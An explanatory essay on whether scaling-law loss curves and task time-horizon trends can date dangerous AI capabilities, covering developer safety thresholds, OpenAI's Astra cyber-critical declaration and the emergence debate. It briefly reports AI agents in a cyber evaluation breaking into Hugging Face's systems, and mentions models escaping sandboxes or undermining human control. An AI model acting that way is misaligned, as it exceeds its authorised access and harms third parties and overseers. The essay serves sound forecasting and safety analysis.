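# Can loss curves and time-horizon trends predict when dangerous AI capabilities arrive?

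## The claim and the two curves it concerns

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) rest largely on two curves. One shows how the error of a language model, a program that learns from text to predict what comes next, falls as developers use more computing power to train it. The other shows how the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has grown with release date. Critics of these forecasts say neither curve shows when a system will be able to do something dangerous, such as run a serious cyberattack, help make a biological weapon or automate AI research.

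### Loss and time horizon

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training loss is the model's average error in these predictions over billions of tokens, so lower is better. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. For example, if the text is "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39 on that token, and a model that gave it 50% has a loss of 0.69.

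A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a smooth function of computing power, model size or data. In its simplest form it is L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the computing power, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to smaller training runs. With logarithmic scales on both axes the formula is a straight line, although the actual trend must flatten somewhere because text is never fully predictable. If b were 0.05, ten times the computing power would cut the loss by about 11%, whatever the starting point. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes trends that hold over several orders of magnitude with only tiny deviations. A developer can therefore estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying for it. The formula doesn't include time, so to predict when models will reach a given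 loss, a forecaster also has to guess how much computing power developers will buy, and when.

The task-length curve does have dates on it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compares models' success on a set of tasks with the time skilled people need for them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher chance of success. The doubling time is how long it takes for the longest horizon of any model to double. If it were six months, a longest horizon of one hour would become four hours after a year and sixteen after two.

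Forecasters also extrapolate trends in scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with an agreed scoring method. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single statistically estimated score. Safety forecasts are meant to predict a different kind of event, which is a model reaching a capability threshold. This is a level of ability, defined in a developer's safety policy or in regulation, at which stronger protections are due.

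### The argument

Set out as an argument, the critics' claim has four premises.

1. Researchers can forecast loss, but a given loss does not tell them which abilities a model has.
2. Time-horizon trends forecast success on one family of tasks, and only roughly.
3. A danger threshold is not a point on either axis.
4. Trends last only while the conditions that produce them last.

Therefore the curves cannot date the arrival of a dangerous capability.

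To predict from a curve when a danger will arrive, one has to extend the curve, infer an ability from the projected value, and then infer what a person or a system could do in the world with that ability. Each step can fail even if the others hold. The forum essay *larger language models may disappoint you* focuses on the second step. It supposes, for the sake of argument, that more data and computing power would eventually turn a language model into a machine with general human-level intelligence. Even then, the same steady fall in loss is compatible with reaching that level in three years or in thirty.

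The premise about thresholds proves little on its own. It is nearly true by definition, since nobody measures the harm of a cyberattack in units of loss or in hours of programming. But an indirect measure can still be useful. Drivers can judge the risk of ice on the road from a thermometer, even though it has no mark for ice, because they know from experience roughly how cold it must be for ice to form. The argument therefore also needs the claim, which its defenders often leave unstated, that nobody yet knows where along the loss or time-horizon axis a given danger begins.

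What follows from the conclusion depends on which of three versions one accepts. The strongest is that the curves carry no information about when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Someone who believed this would give the same odds of a serious AI-run cyberattack next year whether the best time horizon was five minutes or five days, and few people would. The moderate version is that the curves carry some information but cannot date the arrival closely enough to act on. Whether that is true depends on the action. A developer that needs six months to secure a model against theft gains little from a forecast that could be off by three years, but a government planning a ten-year research programme could tolerate that error. The most modest version is that the curves help only when combined with other evidence, such as direct tests of a dangerous ability or an account of what an attacker lacks.

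The answer also depends on whether the forecast is meant to be a date, a range or a warning. A date names a month or a year. A range gives an interval and a probability that the event falls inside it. A warning is a judgement, with no date attached, that the threshold may be near enough to justify testing or protection now. It fails if it comes too late or so often that people stop listening. Suppose, as an invented example, that the best horizon today is one hour, that experts place the threshold for some cyber ability between 8 and 128 hours, and that the doubling time is between four and eight months. The threshold is then three to seven doublings away, or 12 to 56 months. That range is almost four years wide, too wide to give a date, but its early end is only a year away, which is reason enough to begin testing.

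### Where the claim comes from

The best-known statement of the contrast between smooth loss and surprising abilities comes from Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI developer that itself relied on scaling laws. They pointed to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in several sizes in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was correct 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was correct 80% of the time. DeepMind's model Gopher showed a similar pattern on a broad multiple-choice test. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

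Their explanation is statistical. Any single task is a tiny part of everything a model might have to predict, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text hardly moves. They compare this to weather, where the temperature on a given day is harder to forecast than the average for the season. They also describe surprises from models that already exist. People can type anything into a language model, so some abilities stay unknown until somebody happens to try the right input. The makers of the game *AI Dungeon* adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found ways to make it discuss any subject they liked. Because an ability can exist for some time before anyone knows of it, anyone forecasting its "arrival" has to specify whether they mean when a model gains the ability or when somebody discovers it.

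People sometimes conclude more from these examples than they support. No version of GPT-3 had between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the figures cannot show how sudden the change was, and a developer who tested the 13-billion version on addition would have seen a hint of the ability in its 8% accuracy. The paper also says that lower loss tends to go with better average performance across many tasks, and that this reliability makes companies willing to pay for larger models. It argues that general improvement is predictable but particular abilities are not, which is a much weaker claim than the strongest version of the critics' conclusion.

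Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), a group of 24 from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, applied this point to policy in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They defined frontier AI models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as letting a non-expert design and synthesise a new biological or chemical weapon. They chose the word "could" because they thought nobody can reliably predict which model will have such abilities. For the same reason, they argued that regulators should assume the next generation might have them and require risk assessments before release. They admitted that it was unclear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous".

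Anderljung and colleagues treated this unpredictability as a reason for precaution, but they still used the scaling variables. They suggested using a very large amount of training computation, the horizontal axis of the loss curve, as a first way to identify models that need scrutiny. It served as a warning rather than a way to predict when dangerous capabilities would arrive. They also listed stricter standards for the future, including that developers should avoid large jumps in capability from one generation of models to the next. That makes sense if a bigger jump leaves more room for abilities that nobody tested for.

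### The Yudkowsky–Christiano debate

In September 2021, two researchers on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, debated whether trend lines are useful for predicting the arrival of very powerful AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), which Yudkowsky co-founded, began publishing the transcripts that November. The debate started from Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds", which argues that very powerful AI will arrive before incredibly powerful AI, so the effects will build up over years and people can measure them along the way.

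Yudkowsky did not deny that smooth lines exist, but he objected that people can nearly always find one afterwards, while the events they care about happen abruptly. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, he said, it was almost critical and produced next to nothing. He also cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projected the growth of computing power and expected a supercomputer with the capacity for humanlike thought before 2010. Yudkowsky said Moravec was right about the hardware but wrong about everything he derived from it, because his graph left out the algorithms. Christiano answered that Moravec's book could be read as forecasting human-level AI around 2030, in which case Moravec might turn out to be among the most accurate forecasters of his day.

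In later exchanges, critics of extrapolation asked at what level of loss a language model could break into computers and escape onto the internet. That level can't be read off the loss curve. Yudkowsky's comment on the problem puts the fault in our lack of experience rather than in the curves. He said that someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets could have learned where on the smooth lines the jumps in capability occur. We have only one history to learn from, and it is not finished.

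Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view made no near-term predictions that could be used to test it. The two looked for something to bet on and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for students below university level. About 8% of contestants win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the odds. Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, having raised his figure from 4% after going through old contest papers. Yudkowsky put the chance that an AI would have that ability by the end of 2025 at 16% or more. Christiano separately gave a chance of less than 4% that an AI would solve the hardest problem, by which he usually meant the sixth.

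In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal-level results, though the olympiad certified only Google's (Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025). Both systems scored 35 of 42 points, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth, according to Willison's blog (2025). According to a comment under Christiano's post, a prediction market on the gold medal then resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

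Yudkowsky won by a modest amount. He had given an AI gold medal a 16% probability and Christiano had given it 8%, so Yudkowsky earned log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit. Christiano had warned in advance that the bet would provide little evidence about extrapolation as a method, because there was almost no trend in olympiad results to extrapolate and few people had invested in machine theorem-proving. He still expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt passage from weak to overwhelmingly powerful AI, from 30% to perhaps 50%.

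### The case for trend lines

The olympiad bet is a poor guide to how well trend extrapolation has worked in general. Christiano argued in the debate that, historically, extrapolation has worked extraordinarily well compared with other kinds of forecasting. He judges any prediction first by whether it extends a trend, and over how many years. Even his opponents accepted that GPT-3 supported his view, because loss kept falling along the expected line after many researchers had dismissed scaling as naive.

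The board game Go is a harder case for both sides. Many people were shocked when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat professional players in 2015 and 2016. Christiano pointed out that Go programs had gained about one stone of playing strength a year since 1980, and that the first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the programs of four years earlier, roughly in line with that trend. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked the measure in hindsight to make a leap look gradual. Christiano replied that the graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed, but he conceded that DeepMind's later versions came perhaps ten years ahead of the trend.

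Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI systems already perform with some minimal competence. It works badly for tasks they cannot do at all, because when every system scores near zero, the scores have no useful slope, and a straight line through them may put success decades or centuries away. He reproduces a 2016 table of what people then thought AI could do, which doesn't include programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or image generation. For tasks that AI cannot yet do, he would start from what the human brain achieves and estimate how much computation and data a machine would need to match it.

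Erdil also disagrees with those who expect progress to stop, noting that many current arguments for built-in limits on AI systems would have failed if made about the systems of 2016. The extrapolators he criticises expected too little progress, which is the more harmful error when forecasting a danger. His distinction also applies to dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues observed in 2023 that AI systems were already helping to write and debug code, skills that carry over to finding flaws in software, so forecasters of cyber abilities had some early results to extrapolate from. They have no such results for a dangerous task on which every model still fails completely, and the first clear success may come after protections should have been in place.

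## What counts as crossing into dangerous capability

The third premise is that a danger threshold is not a point on either axis. It would be false if developers defined their thresholds by test scores or task lengths, because a forecaster could then extend the trend to that number. Developers publish their definitions, so anyone can check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies' policies and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share.

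### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is in version 3.1, from April. OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI has two levels. High means that a model significantly increases an existing kind of severe risk, and Critical means that it creates a new kind with no precedent. By severe harm OpenAI means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's labels for its thresholds on known and novel chemical or biological weapons. In shortened form, the main thresholds are these:

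| Developer | Threshold | What a model at the threshold does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known weapons (CB-1) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic | Novel weapons (CB-2) | Lets a well-funded team design and deploy a new weapon without one of the few hundred or so specialists it would otherwise need |
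| Anthropic | Automated research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the speed of AI progress |
| OpenAI | Biology, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI | Biology, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention |
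| OpenAI | Cyber, High | Removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
| OpenAI | Cyber, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| OpenAI | Self-improvement, High | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
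| OpenAI | Self-improvement, Critical | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons uplift | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
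| Google DeepMind | Research acceleration | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind | Research automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost |

As written, none of these definitions contains a benchmark score, a level of loss or a task length. Most describe what someone, from a novice to a team with millions of dollars, could now do in the world. Google DeepMind's cyber level is very hard to test because it depends on expected harm, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage. Both depend on attackers and defenders as well as on the model. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber is much easier to test, because an evaluator can check whether a model can break into a hardened browser, although someone still has to decide how many systems count as "many".

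The thresholds for AI research involve a change in the slope of a trend, which extending a steady trend line cannot predict. Anthropic counts its threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at double their earlier rate, provided that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Google DeepMind's acceleration level also requires that progress has already sped up. So does one of OpenAI's two routes to Critical self-improvement, which OpenAI itself labels a lagging indicator.

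The definitions also change. Anthropic revised its AI-research threshold in April 2026, its novel-weapons threshold in May and its AI-research threshold again in July. In April it clarified that "double" refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays level because something else slows it down, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A March forecast of when Anthropic would cross the AI-research threshold was therefore about a somewhat different event from the one now in the policy.

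OpenAI's wording has changed less, but it has also drawn criticism. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cyber vague and objects that it depends on automation, since AI systems might help human attackers enormously before they automate anything. It also calls the Critical threshold extremely high. Less than seventeen months after publishing the definition of that threshold, OpenAI declared that a model had reached it.

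### How a model can cross a threshold without changing

Whether a model crosses a threshold defined by a real-world effect depends on the user's skill, the user's other tools, and the defences in place. For example, suppose a software company publishes a fix for a security flaw, and the fix reveals the flaw to attackers. Criminals without AI need 20 days to build a working attack, but a model can build one in two. If most organisations install the fix after 30 days, the model gives criminals 28 days to attack instead of 10. Because the model has removed a bottleneck, a developer could reasonably rate it High.

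If organisations start installing fixes within a day, nobody can get an attack ready in time, with or without the model. The model then no longer adds anything for this kind of attack, even though its benchmark scores haven't changed. If the organisations go back to installing fixes slowly, the model is over the threshold again.

Free tools can raise or lower how much a model adds to what criminals can already do. If someone releases an ordinary program that also builds the attack in two days, criminals save the same 28 days without the model, so the model no longer adds anything. A free program that runs the model against thousands of targets at once would increase what the model adds, and could move a model that had been safely below the threshold above it.

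Developers have dealt with part of this problem by using a fixed baseline. OpenAI measures help to novices in biology against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares against a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind compares its misuse levels with a baseline without generative AI. A rival's free model therefore can't bring a dangerous model back under those thresholds. These thresholds are also better targets for a forecast, because the baseline doesn't change as models improve.

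But defences change over time. A "hardened" system in 2027 may be much harder to break into than one in 2025, partly because defenders will have used AI models to find and repair its flaws. If defences change slowly, a forecaster can treat them as constant for a year or so without much error, but not if AI systems begin to repair software as fast as other AI systems attack it.

Rival models can also affect how a developer responds to a crossing. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models are similarly capable and less protected, since its own release would then add little risk. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that, among other conditions, it announces the change and remains more protective than the competitor. Two equally capable models could therefore get different protections because they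 were released at different times.

Whether a model has crossed into dangerous capability mostly doesn't depend on the safeguards built into it. OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse a dangerous request, and Google DeepMind defines its capability levels assuming no mitigations. Safeguards do affect whether and when harm follows.

### Four dates

The arrival of a dangerous capability can be dated in four ways. The ability date is when some model, with good tools and prompts, could first do the dangerous thing. The test date is when an available test, run with enough effort, could first have shown that ability. The declaration date is when a developer announces that a model has reached the threshold. The use date is when someone first uses the ability to cause harm, or when an AI system does so without anyone's permission.

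OpenAI took 25 days to move from saying that its model Astra might have Critical cyber capability to saying that it did. On August 7, 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this capability. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, based on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) stated on September 1 that the model met it. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, along with a *Safety overview* (2026).

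OpenAI reports gaining evidence about Astra's abilities between August 7 and September 1. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. So OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra far outperformed the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser test, Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system test, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

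The declaration date is therefore September 1, or August 7 if "cannot rule out" is enough. The test date is early August at the latest. The ability date is unknown because some version of Astra may have been able to do all this weeks or months earlier, during training. OpenAI's rule is to treat any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Some training also continued in August, so the model may have improved a little while the evidence came in.

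The use date also depends on, among other things, who has access to the model and how well its safeguards work. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Harm can also occur before any model reaches the Critical level. In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

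A declaration can also come before the ability. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it "treated as" High in that field, as a precaution. A precautionary designation means that the developer applies the protections due at a threshold because it cannot show that the model is below it. The model may be well short of the threshold, or it may have passed it some time ago. The February 2026 date therefore marks a decision about safeguards and may not be when AI reached High cyber capability.

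Google DeepMind has written this kind of uncertainty into one of its lower thresholds, which it calls tracked capability levels. A model reaches the level for stealth when the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. Better tests might let the company rule this out for longer, so the threshold would be crossed later. Ruling out a capability can also get harder as models improve. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that ruling out its AI-research threshold required more subjective judgement than it would like.

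The developers make these judgements themselves. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis, and the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the limited accountability to outsiders. A company has reason to put off declaring a dangerous capability, because the declaration can delay a product. It may also have some reason to declare early, because caution is good for its reputation.

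For some purposes, the differences between the dates hardly matter. The 25 days between "cannot rule out" and "meets" are negligible in a forecast with a range of several years, and a developer that needs a warning may even prefer the precautionary date, since protections begin then. The differences matter more when forecasters use past declarations to estimate where on a curve a dangerous capability appears. If time horizons double every four months and a declaration comes six months before or after the capability actually arrives, the time horizon at the declaration is off by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8.

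### Replacing the threshold with a task

A forecaster who finds "additional expected harm" too vague can ask about a proxy task instead. This is a concrete piece of work whose completion is a sign that a threshold is near, such as building a working attack from a published flaw. Developers already rely on proxies. OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold. Its biology tests cover the information a person would need at each of five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds, which can draw on test results, to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

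With a proxy, the forecaster can ask, for example, when a model will complete 80% of the attacks that take a specialist a week. People can check the answer, and forecasters can predict it by fitting a curve to similar tasks. A proxy also separates disagreement about when models will pass the test from disagreement about whether passing it makes a serious attack more likely.

In December 2025, OpenAI made a forecast of this kind based on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 had scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected later models to continue this trend and prepared for High capability. Within about two months it was treating a model as High, so the trend had worked as a warning.

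It would have been much less useful for setting a date. The score rose 49 points in three months, so a straight line reaches 100% about six weeks later, in early January, but those figures didn't show the score at which a model becomes High. Once models score 100%, the test also can't be used to distinguish a High model from a Critical one, and OpenAI did not declare a model Critical until September.

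Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench caused the same problem. OpenAI replaced the benchmark with a test that uses newer flaws. The new test measures the ability better but is a worse basis for a forecast, because it has no past results to extrapolate. Developers have good reason to keep changing their tests as models improve, even though forecasters need tests that stay the same.

Developers can also change what they count as dangerous, as Anthropic did. Under its first policy, one benchmark for autonomous ability was a set of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, which is nearly a point on the time-horizon axis. In October 2024 the company made its autonomy threshold a prompt for more testing instead of an automatic trigger for stronger protections, because it no longer believed the abilities it had first described were dangerous enough to require them. It also stopped specifying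 tests in advance, reasoning that they could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. Even an accurate forecast of when models would manage the original tasks could therefore have given the wrong date for stronger protections.

How much can be learned from the predicted date for a proxy task depends on how the task relates to the harm. If a model must be able to do the task before anyone could use it to cause the harm, the task is necessary, and its predicted date is the earliest date for the danger, which is useful for a warning. If a model that can do the task could certainly cause the harm, the task is sufficient, and its predicted date is the latest date for the danger. One task of each kind would give a range. Tasks that are necessary but not sufficient are fairly easy to find. For cyberattacks, breaking into a hardened browser comes close to being both, at least until the browser's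 makers repair the flaws. In biology, even if a model can answer every question about laboratory technique, it takes trials with people to find out whether a novice could make a weapon with its help.

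## From training loss to particular abilities

The critics' first premise is that researchers can forecast a model's loss but can't tell from it which abilities the model has. There is good evidence that they can forecast loss. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether they can infer abilities from it, and the answer depends on the task, the training text and what the developer does after the main stage of training.

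### Forecasting the loss of GPT-4

The simple formula L = a × C^(−b) does not allow for the flattening of the trend, so researchers usually add a constant:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L is again the loss, and C is the computing power. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of computing power removes. More computing power reduces only the term A × C^(−α). A sets how large that term is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as C grows.

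Suppose, as an invented example, that the irreducible loss E is 1.7, the scaling exponent α is 0.05, and the largest existing model has a loss of 2.7. The reducible part of its loss is then 1.0. Ten times the computing power multiplies that part by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the total loss falls to 2.59. A hundred times the computing power lowers the total to 2.49. The first tenfold increase cuts the reducible part by 11% but the total loss by only 4%.

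OpenAI used a formula of this form to predict the loss of GPT-4, released in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its engineers fitted the curve to models trained by the same methods with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results from it. They measured the loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. The final loss closely matched the prediction.

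They also tried to predict an ability. HumanEval is a set of problems in which a model has to write a short program in the language Python, and the pass rate is the share of its attempts that work. For a group of problems, OpenAI found roughly that

average of −log(pass rate) = B × C^(−k)

where B and k are positive constants. As computing power grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate rises towards 100%. OpenAI fitted this formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and recorded its predictions before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. For the third-easiest group, the one it published in detail, the prediction was very accurate. The others came out almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

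This is a success for forecasting, but the exclusions limit what it shows. The formula requires a pass rate that researchers can measure in small models, so OpenAI applied it only to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. So it works for abilities that small models already have in a weak form. Erdil's objection to extrapolating from zero applies to the rest, including any dangerous task on which all the smaller models fail. OpenAI also wrote that some capabilities remained hard to predict. For example, on a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

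*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) explains why a formula like OpenAI's might hold. The probability of writing a whole correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if the loss on each token falls as a power law in model size N, the pass rate has the form exp(−c × N^(−α)). This derivation requires that the loss on every token of the answer can fall to nearly zero and that all of them improve at the same rate. Those conditions are plausible for a short program with one natural solution, but much less so for a long task with many ways to go wrong.

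### How a smooth average can hide abrupt changes

Ganguli and colleagues point out that a single task hardly affects the average loss. Suppose one token in 100,000 belongs to a certain type of problem, and a model's loss on those tokens drops abruptly from 5 to 0.5. The average loss falls by 4.5 divided by 100,000, or 0.000045, which is too small to notice in a loss of 2.59.

Many abrupt changes can add up to a smooth curve. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) develops a theory of how this could happen, building on earlier work that treats prediction as a long list of separate subtasks, which a model learns in order of usefulness. In one simple case, the model learns each subtask in a single step, and learning the k-th subtask lowers the loss by an amount proportional to 1/k². The loss still to be removed then follows a power law, falling to about a tenth of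 a unit after ten subtasks, a hundredth after 100 and a thousandth after 1,000.

Brill tested the theory only on small artificial datasets. The theory also allows for data with one dominant structure, which a model approximates more and more finely without learning separate subtasks. The loss curve would be smooth whether or not the model learns separate subtasks, so its smoothness is no evidence about whether abilities arrive gradually.

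Abrupt changes can also come from the way a task combines its steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all succeed and, for simplicity, that the steps are independent. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^20.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | about 0.1% |
| 0.80 | about 1% |
| 0.90 | about 12% |
| 0.95 | about 36% |
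| 0.99 | about 82% |

A tester who gives each of these models 50 attempts will probably see no successes from the first and at most one or two from the second. The third will succeed about six times, and the last about 41 times. The ability seems to appear suddenly in these results, even though success on the individual steps rose steadily.

A forecaster who measured success on each step would have anticipated the rise in success on the whole task, but small errors in the per-step forecast would still produce large errors in the forecast for the task. If the predicted success rate for each step is 95%, give or take 2 percentage points, the prediction for a 20-step task ranges from 23% to 54%. Real steps are also rarely independent. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than multiplying the success rates of the steps would suggest.

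### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a graph, the score stays near random guessing until the model reaches a certain scale, then rises well above it. The paper plots eight examples from five families of models against training computation, measured in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations.

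On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, GPT-3 models scored near zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did so until about 10²³ FLOP, roughly five times as much computation. Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better training data might lower it.

The Word in Context test, in which models decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how a flat score can mislead experts. Even the largest versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing without such a redesign. It was trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly five times the computation used for the largest models that had failed.

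Wei and colleagues also considered whether the scoring might create the jumps. For six tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it improved among small models whose scores were flat. This hidden progress did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise. They noted that jumps also occurred in classification tasks, where a model picks a category and does not have to get a long answer exactly right.

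The best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), argues that the choice of metric produces most of the apparent jumps. As in the 20-step example, if an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are right, accuracy is roughly the per-token success rate raised to the power L, so a smooth improvement in the per-token rate looks like a sudden jump in accuracy.

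"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On longer answers, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. Edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to make an answer correct, improved smoothly on the same answers. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on accuracy. They had seemed unable to do the task only because the original tests had too few questions to detect rare successes.

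Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that supplied many of the reported jumps. The emergent abilities that earlier researchers had labelled by hand appeared under only four of its 39 preferred metrics. More than 92% appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, which check whether the model rated the correct option highest and whether its answer matched the correct one exactly. This concentration is informative because BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, rather than with only those two metrics. For the language model LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

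The arithmetic experiment had the same weakness as the earlier GPT-3 figures, because none of the four model sizes then publicly available was between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, working with a larger group, found that better metrics were often not enough to make scores predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. It followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score and checked at each stage how closely the result tracked computing power.

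Much of the predictability disappeared when the calculation included the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% out of all the text that might come next and gives each wrong option 1%, so it picks the correct answer. A larger model gives the correct answer 10% but one of the wrong options 12%, so it picks the wrong one. The larger model's loss on the correct answer is lower, at 2.3 compared with 3.9, but it scores zero on the question and the small model scores one. To predict the score, a forecaster must also predict the probability of each wrong option, which the usual scaling laws do not cover.

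On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability tracked computing power closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when Schaeffer and colleagues counted only the probabilities of the available options, and fell further when they marked answers as right or wrong. The Brier score, which had removed the jumps in the 2023 study, did not restore the lost predictability, so a smooth score can still be hard to forecast. These results concern individual questions and models of up to 13 billion parameters, and an average over many questions will be steadier.

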